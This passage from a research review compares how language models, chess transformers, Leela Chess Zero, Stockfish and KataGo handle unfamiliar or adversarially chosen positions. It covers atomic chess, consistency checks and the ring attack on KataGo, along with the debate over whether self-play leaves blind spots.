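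Co and Konuganti took 100 positions from ordinary games and 100 from atomic games. In every position, the best move under the ordinary rules is a severe blunder under the atomic rules. In these positions, the models' moves reduced their winning chances 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Models repeatedly worked out correctly why a move fails under the atomic rules and then played it anyway.

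The boards were identical under both sets of rules, so odd piece placement can't explain the gap. The gap was hidden when Co and Konuganti compared positions without selecting them for conflict between the two sets of rules. This makes it less likely that the gap arose simply because atomic chess is harder for the models, which have probably read much less about it.

Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* selects positions to measure worst-case performance. The result resembles a blind spot more closely than the broad decline on random boards does, because the models' average play in the variant does not reveal it and an opponent would have to know which positions to aim for.

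### A chess network without search or a filter

A network can also follow the rules in unfamiliar positions while playing much worse moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The network, which is neither a general language model nor a self-play engine, reads a FEN and outputs a move without search. It has no filter for illegal moves, so its mistakes about the rules are visible, unlike Lc0's.

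Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on several other kinds it had never seen.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's best move | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
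| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. The high top-ten figure for this variant means little, because a player has at most 20 legal first moves.

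The network followed the rules fairly well even on boards with up to fifteen knights, but its moves there were very poor. These boards have roughly 70 legal moves, so a random one would be among Stockfish's top ten about as often as the network's choice. Some of these boards may offer many winning moves, in which case disagreeing with Stockfish matters little. But the network's agreement with Stockfish also dropped by almost half in game positions with extra pieces.

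On the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, across 342 positions that had a pin. Like GPT-5's failures when in check, these moves left the network's king under attack.

The good results on puzzles with promoted pieces call for some caution, because each puzzle has a single best move, often part of a standard tactic, and an extra queen elsewhere on the board may not change the tactic much. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters on positions and their best moves. On puzzle tests, it beat two chess-trained language models more than a hundred times its size. Tang attributes high puzzle scores mainly to pattern matching.

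Whole games are a harder test. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues was about 115 rating points stronger than level 2 in ordinary chess and about 124 points weaker than level 2 in Chess960. Unfamiliar starting positions thus lowered its rating relative to level 2 by about 240 points, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

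On Lichess, where it played people and bots, the network did about equally well in ordinary chess, with a rating of 1550, and in Chess960, with a rating of 1571. The two ratings come from separate pools, but its rank also changed little. It was better than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also get weaker in Chess960 because they too rely on memorized openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

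If they are right, this is indirect evidence of how people cope with unfamiliar positions, which the study by Pleiss and colleagues lacks. It suggests that human players share much of the network's decline. The evidence is weak, though, because Mészáros and colleagues couldn't control who played against the network.

A result from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) fits their explanation. A similar network with 9 million parameters had a Lichess blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 against bots in Chess960. Many bots search for their moves, so they depend less on remembering openings. The drop of about 500 points is a rough figure because the ratings again come from different pools.

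Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network gave legal moves 96% of the time and won 107 of 500 games against an engine for chess variants, which put it in last place. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the version for ICML 2026, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

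The network's 90% legal moves on the knight-filled boards and Gemini's 48% on random boards do not establish that specialized training keeps a model's moves legal in unfamiliar positions, because the boards differ. Black has only a king on the knight-filled boards, so White, who is to move, can never be in check. On random boards without a check, GPT-5 at moderate effort gave legal answers 99% of the time. A direct comparison would need both kinds of model to play on the same boards, and Pleiss and colleagues propose testing specialized chess networks on positions like theirs.

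## Whether equivalent positions get the same evaluation

Random boards may be both harder and less familiar than book openings, so it's difficult to say why a player does worse on them. A consistency test avoids this problem by changing a position in a way that can't affect who is winning, then checking whether the player's evaluation stays the same. If it doesn't, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong.

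If two equivalent positions get different evaluations, at least one evaluation is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which one or what the right evaluation would be. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) built such a test for chess engines because the engines play better than anyone who might check their evaluations. The test works equally well on weak players, so it can be used on both a language model and Lc0.

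Passing the test doesn't show that a player is any good, because a program that calls every position equal would pass easily.

### Which changes preserve the value

| Change | When it preserves the value |
|---|---|
| Swap the colours and flip the board top to bottom | Always, if the side to move, the castling rights and any en passant square change too |
| Mirror the board left to right | When neither side has castling rights |
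| Turn the board by 90° or 180° and keep the colours | When there are no pawns and no castling rights |
| Play the only legal move | Always |

The colour swap works because the rules treat the two sides alike. A left-right mirror moves White's king from e1 to d1, so a side that could castle before no longer can. Turning the board doesn't work because pawns move in only one direction. After a quarter turn they would face the side of the board but would still have to move up or down. A half turn takes a white pawn from a7, one step from promotion, to h2, as far from promotion as a pawn can be.

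Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write the rule for symmetries as

$$V(g \cdot s) = \chi(g)\,V(s)$$

Here *V* is the true value of position *s* from White's side, and *g* is the change. The factor χ is −1 if the change swaps the colours and +1 if it doesn't. If a player's two evaluations miss this relation by 300 centipawns, at least one of them is wrong by 150 or more.

In one of their examples, Black is to move:

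`4q2r/2pbnpnp/pr2k3/1pP4N/N3p1Pp/P1P1P2B/R4R2/2BK4 b - - 1 32`

To swap the colours, one reverses the order of the eight rows, exchanges capital and small letters, and gives White the move:

`2bk4/r4r2/p1p1p2b/n3P1pP/1Pp4n/PR2K3/2PBNPNP/4Q2R w - - 1 32`

Black has the only queen in the first position, and White has it in the second. Stockfish gives −447 and +425 from White's side, close to the exact reversal that the rule requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 both times. Its first answer nearly matched Stockfish's, so the model would have scored very well on a test of the original position alone, but its second answer had the wrong side winning. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which are perfectly consistent but nearly 300 centipawns too close to zero.

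### How six language models did

Hu and colleagues gave six models 500 pairs of positions for each kind of change. Most of the positions came from random legal moves. For the half turn, they also removed the pawns. In another test, the second version of each position was a list, in words, of the pieces and their squares. The models had to evaluate each position in centipawns from White's side. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before it answered.

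A pair counts as consistent here if the two evaluations are within 300 centipawns of what the rule requires, a generous limit that is about the value of a knight or bishop. The table gives consistent pairs as a share of all 500, so a missing answer or an unsupported claim of forced mate counts against the model. The last column is the average error against Stockfish, in centipawns.

| Model | Colour swap | Left-right mirror | FEN to words | Half turn | Error |
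|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 94.4% | 3.2% | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 2.8% | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.6% | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.0% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 10.6% | 736 |

Among pairs with two ordinary evaluations, the average shift under the colour swap ranged from 199 centipawns for Claude to 786 for Grok. Under the mirror, it ranged from 95 for Kimi to 747 for Gemini.

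Replacing the FEN with a list of pieces in words made little difference to the four more accurate models. They apparently understood both formats about equally well, which suggests that the format alone doesn't explain their poor evaluations. But the positions in this test seem to have been closer to ordinary games than those in the other tests, and a FEN may be harder to read when the position is unusual.

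All six models failed on the half turn. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models depend on the usual look of a FEN, with Black's home rows first. A half turn reverses that order, but swapping the colours and flipping the board keeps black pieces at the top, which may be why the models did much better on that change.

Removing the pawns can't explain the whole failure. The models declined to evaluate 355 of the 3,000 positions before the half turn and 1,367 after it, often on the mistaken grounds that one side had two kings. The half turn also removed castling rights in 223 of the 500 pairs, but Stockfish's evaluations of the two versions still agreed to within 80 centipawns, so the lost rights are unlikely to matter much.

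These results fit the definition of a blind spot fairly well, because a whole class of positions got far worse evaluations than usual. The models didn't have to choose moves, though, so the study doesn't show how badly they would play in these positions. Such positions would also rarely come up in a real game, which limits how useful the weakness would be to an opponent.

### Whether accurate models are also stable

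The first version of the study reported that a half turn of the board shifted GPT-5.1's evaluations by an average of 2,531 centipawns and Claude's by 627. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.1 was accurate but brittle, because it had memorized the evaluations of standard patterns.

The revised version drops this contrast. The averages include only pairs in which both positions got an ordinary evaluation, which was 366 pairs for GPT-5.1 and 48 for Claude. In the other 452 pairs, Claude claimed a forced mate or gave no evaluation for at least one position. Claude's average had looked better because it excluded most of Claude's failures. Over all 500 pairs, each model was consistent about 3% of the time.

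Without the half turn, the more accurate models also tend to be more stable. Ranking the models by their average shift on the other changes gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that GPT-5.1 and Claude swap first and second place. This average includes a looser test that compares positions one move apart, where some change in the evaluation may be right.

Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a model whose evaluations shift a lot must have large errors on at least some of those positions. The order of the models depends on the measure. GPT-5.1 has the smallest average shift, but three models have a smaller share of inconsistent pairs. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit between 200 and 500 centipawns, the order of the best four models changed, while Gemini and Grok stayed at the bottom. So the two least accurate models were clearly the least stable, but the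 results don't give a reliable order for the other four.

It can't show how reasoning affects the results either. Gemini was the only model that reasoned, and it did badly. But it differs from the other models in many other ways, and 144 of its calls ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

### Refusing to evaluate illegal positions

Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 positions that can't occur in a legal game, for example because a white pawn stands on the first row. These have no correct evaluation, so a model should refuse to give one. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the table also shows how often each model gave no evaluation for the 1,000 legal positions in the colour-swap test.

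| Model | Refused illegal positions | No evaluation for legal positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 2.4% |

The figures for legal positions include calls that failed for technical reasons, especially for Kimi and Gemini. GPT-5.1 probably has the best result, because it refused nine out of ten illegal positions and very few legal ones. Gemini's higher refusal rate is less impressive because it also left many legal positions unevaluated.

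The prompt made the task easier by telling the models to check for extra kings, pawns on the first or last row and impossible castling rights, and to refuse to evaluate the position if they found any. DeepSeek still evaluated more than half of the illegal positions. It gave White a winning score of 10,000 centipawns in a position with a white pawn on g1. Hu and colleagues accessed the models through the developers' servers, so they can't rule out that a filter separate from the model made some of the refusals.

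One shouldn't expect an engine to reject illegal positions. Stockfish evaluated the position with the pawn on g1 at +511 without reporting an error. Its search never produces illegal positions from legal ones, so it doesn't need to detect them.

### Leela Chess Zero under the same kind of test

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Lc0 with 400 search nodes per evaluation, enough for it to play far better than any human. Lc0 evaluates positions on a scale from −1 to +1, where a change of 0.5 is the difference between an even game and an expected score of 75%.

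They used four checks. For three of them, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games and either swapped the colours, played the only legal move, or played the move Lc0 recommended. The last of these is a little looser than the others because, even if the recommended move is the best one, the evaluation can drift slightly as the end of the game gets closer. Otherwise it shouldn't change. For the fourth check, they generated 200,000 pawnless positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, turned and mirrored each board in seven ways, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

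| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawnless board turned or mirrored | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master game, Lc0 gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force mate.

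Lc0's excellent result on the colour swap probably comes mostly from its board encoding, which programmers built in as they did the move generator, rather than from what it learned. Lc0 follows AlphaZero's design and always turns the board to the side of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for both versions of a colour-swapped position.

Lc0 has no such help on the pawnless boards. These boards are also unlike anything in a normal game, and taking the largest of several differences in evaluation makes a big one more likely. Any of these could explain Lc0's higher failure rate on them.

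More search made Lc0 more consistent. With a single node, meaning the network's evaluation without look-ahead, playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. This fell to 0.5% with 100 nodes, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues call the later improvement slow because increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the disagreement.

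Random sampling also misses many failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the boards that produce the largest disagreements. At 1,600 nodes, disagreements above 0.5 made up 0.05% of random pawnless boards and between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards that the algorithm tried. Because the algorithm makes new boards from old ones, many of these failures may be variants of the same mistake. The study doesn't establish whether the failures share a feature, so they may not be a blind spot.

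### What causes the disagreements in Stockfish

Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15 for every relation they tested, on more than 40,000 positions. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced this result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) but objected to the test conditions. The earlier test had Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, and many of its positions were random boards, endgames or mate problems. With positions from real games and deeper search, Stockfish was much more consistent. For any given position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

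Martin and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. An engine of this type can't search every line to the same depth, so it searches moves late in its list less deeply. Flipping the board can reorder the list, so the engine searches different lines. The effect can be large even at a depth of 20 half-moves. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 of a pawn, but after a colour swap, it gave the same side an advantage of 2.17 pawns.

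Martin and colleagues regard this as a property of the search rather than a bug. A player who relies on the evaluation still gets a wrong one in at least one of the two positions. The error comes from stopping the search too early, which makes it different from a network's misjudgement of a type of position.

An experiment by Fluri and colleagues also suggests that the amount of search matters a lot. They tested an older form of Stockfish with a handcrafted evaluation, using either a very long search or only 81,000 nodes. The share of colour-swapped positions whose evaluation changed by more than 0.25 was 1.4% with the long search and 4.5% with the short one. With Stockfish's modern neural evaluation and 81,000 nodes, the share was 4.7%.

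### Setting the language models beside Lc0

The colour swap is the closest there is to a test run on both kinds of system. Among pairs with two ordinary evaluations, a language model's two evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns in 18% (Claude and DeepSeek) to 53% (Grok) of cases. Under the Lichess conversion from the first section, 300 centipawns in an even position equals about 25 percentage points of winning chances, or 0.5 on Lc0's scale. Lc0's evaluation changed by that much in fewer than 40 of 400,000 positions.

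The true difference could be much smaller than the measured one. Lc0 evaluated positions from master games, which resemble the games it plays against itself, while the language models evaluated positions from random moves, where every player does worse (see the previous section). One side is also more likely to be far ahead after random moves. In such positions, a shift from +1,200 to +1,600 centipawns counts as a failure for a language model but would be very small on Lc0's scale.

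Converting between scales is risky even when both players are engines. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing their Stockfish and Lc0 figures, because Stockfish reports a win as certain when it is only very likely, which enlarges the differences between its evaluations. By that reasoning, Stockfish's 4.7% and Lc0's 0.01% on the colour swap don't show that Stockfish is hundreds of times less consistent.

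The pawnless boards make a somewhat better comparison, since they were artificial in both studies and Lc0's design doesn't make the turned versions look alike. Lc0's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on about one board in 1,100, even though it was tested on seven changed versions of each. No language model was consistent on more than 10.6% of its pairs. Lc0's set was easier in one respect, because both sides always had equal material, and a player that mixes up the two sides makes a smaller error when neither is far ahead. But unequal material can't explain why the language models so often misread the board as having a second king, a mistake Lc0 can't make because it receives the pieces on a grid.

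Search is the other big difference. Lc0 examined hundreds of positions before each evaluation, while five of the six language models answered immediately. Without search, Lc0's network changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 after 3.2% of its own recommended moves, about a hundred times as often as with 400 nodes. Much of Lc0's consistency therefore comes from search rather than from what its network learned in self-play. Lc0 limited to a single node would be the closest match for a language model that answers without reasoning, but Fluri and colleagues didn't report single-node results for the colour swap or the pawnless boards.

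## Blind spots of self-play engines

Lc0 rarely contradicted itself on the positions that Fluri and colleagues sampled, but we can infer little from a sample about how an engine performs against an opponent who chooses the positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent, called an adversary, against KataGo, the strongest public Go program of the time. KataGo lost more than 97% of the games, even when it searched enough to be far stronger than any human. The adversary played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

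### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. In the games KataGo lost, its stones formed a closed ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, which decided the game. KataGo usually estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

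The adversary's network started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early version and later stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, because its task was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

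An earlier adversary had tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game under a scoring rule for computer Go. Other researchers objected that KataGo would have won those games under normal scoring. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this version of KataGo, which produced the ring attack, so the objection doesn't apply to that attack.

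| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games with ten million visits per move. A visit is one simulation of the search, and ten million of them take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

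People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Other Go programs share KataGo's blind spot for ring positions. The adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another program that beats top professionals. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should win none of these games. Human players have since beaten several other strong programs with the same attack.

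### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a repaired network playing with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

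| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
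| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This failure is odd because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids.

In the second defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official training. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, though rarely in every game. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, still beat it at 512 visits. That attack nearly always failed at 4,096 visits,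 so the defence gave some protection.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 visits, but it still lost to the ring attack.

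The successful rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can defend against all of them in the same way. The networks apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what the rings have in common.

### Extra stones that should change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for single positions in which Go programs make obvious mistakes. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that were worth no more than a pass. They used KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the extra stones left the winning chances almost unchanged and that the tested program's original move was still good. An attack succeeded if the program played a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

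KataGo made such a mistake in at least one altered position from 13 of 19 games with 50 simulations per move, and from all 19 with 25 simulations. Each game has about 600,000 altered positions on average, and one mistake is enough for the game to count, so these figures don't mean that harmless stones usually confuse KataGo.

Three amateur players checked 100 examples from across the experiments. They quickly recognized the extra stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could always see the mistake when a network had chosen its move without search, but in only 70% of cases when the program had searched.

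Part of the problem is move order. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves, which here are the meaningless stones. In one example, the network found the right move once its input ended with the opponent's relevant move instead. Averaging the network's output over two move orders reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on the bare network from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues object that the move history in these attacks is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo itself played a pointless move. The test therefore shows that KataGo can fail on a position it should handle correctly, but it is weaker evidence than the ring attack about what happens in a game. Lan and colleagues had no method of steering KataGo into the positions they found.

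### Fortresses and Penrose positions in chess

Chess has no equivalent of a harmless extra stone, and much of the evidence there comes from positions that people composed to fool computers. Many of them are fortresses, in which the weaker side can't win but has a defence that the stronger side can't break. The best known is a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose, with White to move:

`8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8 w - - 0 1`

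Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. But both sides' pawns lock in Black's queen, rooks and king, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the white king on light squares. If White captures a rook, the black queen gets out and Black wins. A person can see this in a minute or two, while a program that judges by the usual piece values rates the position as hopeless for White.

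In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained versions of AlphaZero and tested them on chess puzzles, including a set of 53 fortresses and Penrose positions. A version with a short training run solved 3.6% of that set, even with a million simulations per position. After they let it start some of its self-play games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.2%.

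AlphaZero had practised on the same positions used to test it, so results on separate positions are more informative. After training on a random part of the set, it solved 88.2% of the remaining puzzles. When it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on the other, it solved only 11.8%. Self-play could therefore teach it to handle this kind of position, but what it learned carried over only to similar ones, much as with KataGo's rings.

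Lc0 also has trouble with fortresses. According to Zahavy and colleagues, a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found that the best Lc0 network failed on some of them even after a million simulations. In many cases it had not explored the right move enough, and in others it played the right move but misjudged the position.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to reduce these weaknesses by training a team of ten players inside one network. All but one received a small reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, and the whole team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero. The team was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero when the best player for each opening played the game. The researchers chose that player using results from other games with the same opening against the same opponent, so a team without those results would gain less. The strongest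 single player was about 30 points stronger than AlphaZero.

The team's main benefit on puzzles was that at least one player often found the solution. On 200 puzzles that had given engines trouble over the years, counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it gave a gain of about 25% over the strongest player alone, according to the study. A rule that chose between the players' moves without seeing the solutions gained 9%. On the Penrose set, the rule brought no measurable gain in the fully trained version. The team also did better than its strongest player did with the same number of attempts, so the gain came from the variety of players and not just from extra tries.

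### Why self-play might leave blind spots

One explanation is that self-play covers too narrow a range of positions. Suppose both copies of the network wrongly rate a ring as safe. Neither side then has a reason to attack or protect it, so few games end with its capture. Training barely corrects the value estimate, and the next generation of games repeats the mistake. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program explores only a tiny part of the game. AlphaZero plays its first 30 moves with some randomness, but it mostly picks moves that its search favours.

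Self-play engines may also forget what they learned early in training. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a Go version of AlphaZero, which predicted a win until both players passed and it lost. Their best guess was that AlphaZero had seen such positions only at the very beginning of its training and had forgotten that they were lost.

Practice from puzzle positions supports the explanation that narrow experience causes blind spots, because the same learning method solved most of the puzzles once its games included those positions. Narrow experience can explain how KataGo's blind spot arose, but not why it persisted through nine rounds of training against adversaries. By the end of those rounds, nearly a fifth of KataGo's training games were against an opponent that used rings, yet it still lost to new rings.

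That failure suggests a problem with what the networks can easily learn. The vision transformer showed that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. But the transformer was also a deep network that learned by self-play, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

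*Impartial Games* (2022) offers a rival explanation of some chess failures. It presents positions in which Lc0 misses the winning move because that move depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Parity can decide, for example, which side runs out of harmless moves first. If such patterns are hard for neural networks to learn, training on a wider range of games might help little, and a network trained on human games could have the same weakness.

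Limited search can make all of these errors worse. The search may barely explore a good move if the network gives it a low probability. In Timbers and colleagues' games, AlphaZero's network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not consider it until the very end. In the Go example with the misleading last move, 50 simulations were too few for KataGo to find the right reply. AlphaZero solved more puzzles when Zahavy and colleagues made it explore more during training.

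But a lack of search can't be the original cause, because search can only correct errors the network already makes. Ten million visits failed to protect KataGo, probably because its errors about rings were all in the same direction and so didn't average out.

### Deliberate search and ordinary play

Researchers found most of these engine failures by deliberately searching for them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it for practice and analysis. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before they trained an adversary for about 2,200 GPU-days. The chess puzzles came from people trying to confuse engines, and Lan and colleagues examined a huge number of altered positions.

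Language models fail even when no opponent is searching for their weaknesses. Liu and colleagues let models play, and GPT-4.1 without a board chose an illegal move in 3.7% of its answers, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. The published failures of the two kinds of system therefore aren't comparable, because the ring attack shows the worst that a determined opponent can do to KataGo, while an illegal-move rate measures a language model's ordinary play. A language model could also have blind spots as severe as KataGo's, hidden among its many other mistakes.

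Nobody appears to have published a search of this kind against a general language model at chess. Co and Konuganti's atomic-chess test comes fairly close because it uses positions where the usual best move is a blunder, but they chose the positions by a rule and did not adapt them to each model's mistakes.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes an adversarial attack on small models trained only on chess. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, to predict moves in human, engine or random games. The models with large training sets gave legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. The attacker then played each model from 1,000 openings, always choosing the legal move that would make the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

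The attack forced errors from all 24 models. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in just under 40% of games against the attacker, compared with 11% against an opponent that moved at random. When games began with 30 random moves by each side, the rates rose to 86% and 50%. An opponent could therefore find positions where the model broke the rules, even though its rate of legal moves in ordinary games was high.

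Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing moves that would make a probe misread the model's internal board. This worked less well than random moves against the same model. About four-fifths of the illegal moves the model made in response were also illegal on the board the probe read, so misreading the board can't explain them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the internal board has little influence on the moves in most of their models. That conflicts with Karvonen's experiment, in which removing a piece from the internal board changed the moves. But their probe read the last layer, and Karvonen found the board most clearly in earlier layers, so they may have tested a copy of the board that the model no longer uses.

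The same attack would be difficult to try on a leading language model because it needs the probability of every illegal reply, which the developers' services don't normally provide in full. A search like that of Lan and colleagues needs only the model's moves, but a great many of them. Their two-stone attack on KataGo with 50 simulations required about 90,000 evaluations by KataGo per game. If each evaluation took 3,400 tokens, the number GPT-5 used on an easy position at moderate effort, each game would require roughly 300 million tokens.

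## Whether training on human games and text gives fewer blind spots

The engine failures in the previous section suggest an argument in favour of language models:

- Self-play engines have blind spots because their own games cover too narrow a range of positions.
- Games between people cover many of the positions that self-play leaves out.
- A general language model turns this wider coverage into chess skill.
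- So a general language model has fewer blind spots than a self-play engine.

The conclusion needs all three premises. A model could have read about every kind of position and still play most of them badly.

### Does narrow self-play cause the blind spots?

The best evidence that training on human games and text gives fewer blind spots comes from AlphaZero, which solved most of the fortress puzzles once some of its training games started from them. The best evidence that narrow experience isn't the only cause of blind spots is that KataGo still lost to new rings after nearly a fifth of its training games had been against opponents that used rings.

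An engine's ability to recognize fortresses may also depend partly on the design of its network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that detects fortresses and trapped pieces that top traditional engines struggle with. The design belongs to the Lc0 project, whose networks learn from self-play. If this one did too, a network trained by self-play can learn to detect fortresses.

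A comparison by Tang provides little evidence on whether human data gives fewer blind spots. Tang trained two copies of a small network to give the best move in a position. One copy learned from 13.3 million Lichess puzzle positions, the other from 54,681 positions in games between full-strength Stockfish and weakened versions of it. On checkmate puzzles, the first gave legal moves 98.5% of the time and the second 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data. But the first copy had 244 times as many positions, and the second trained on each position about twelve times as often, which encourages memorization. The test also used the same kind of puzzle that the first copy had trained on.

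Self-play engines play some positions badly partly because they rarely encountered them in training. This is enough to support the argument that training on human games gives fewer blind spots, provided that human games contain those positions.

### Do human games contain the missing positions?

People have played enough games to train a chess network. The network in *Maia-2* (2024) trained on 169 million Lichess games with 9.1 billion positions, while AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself.

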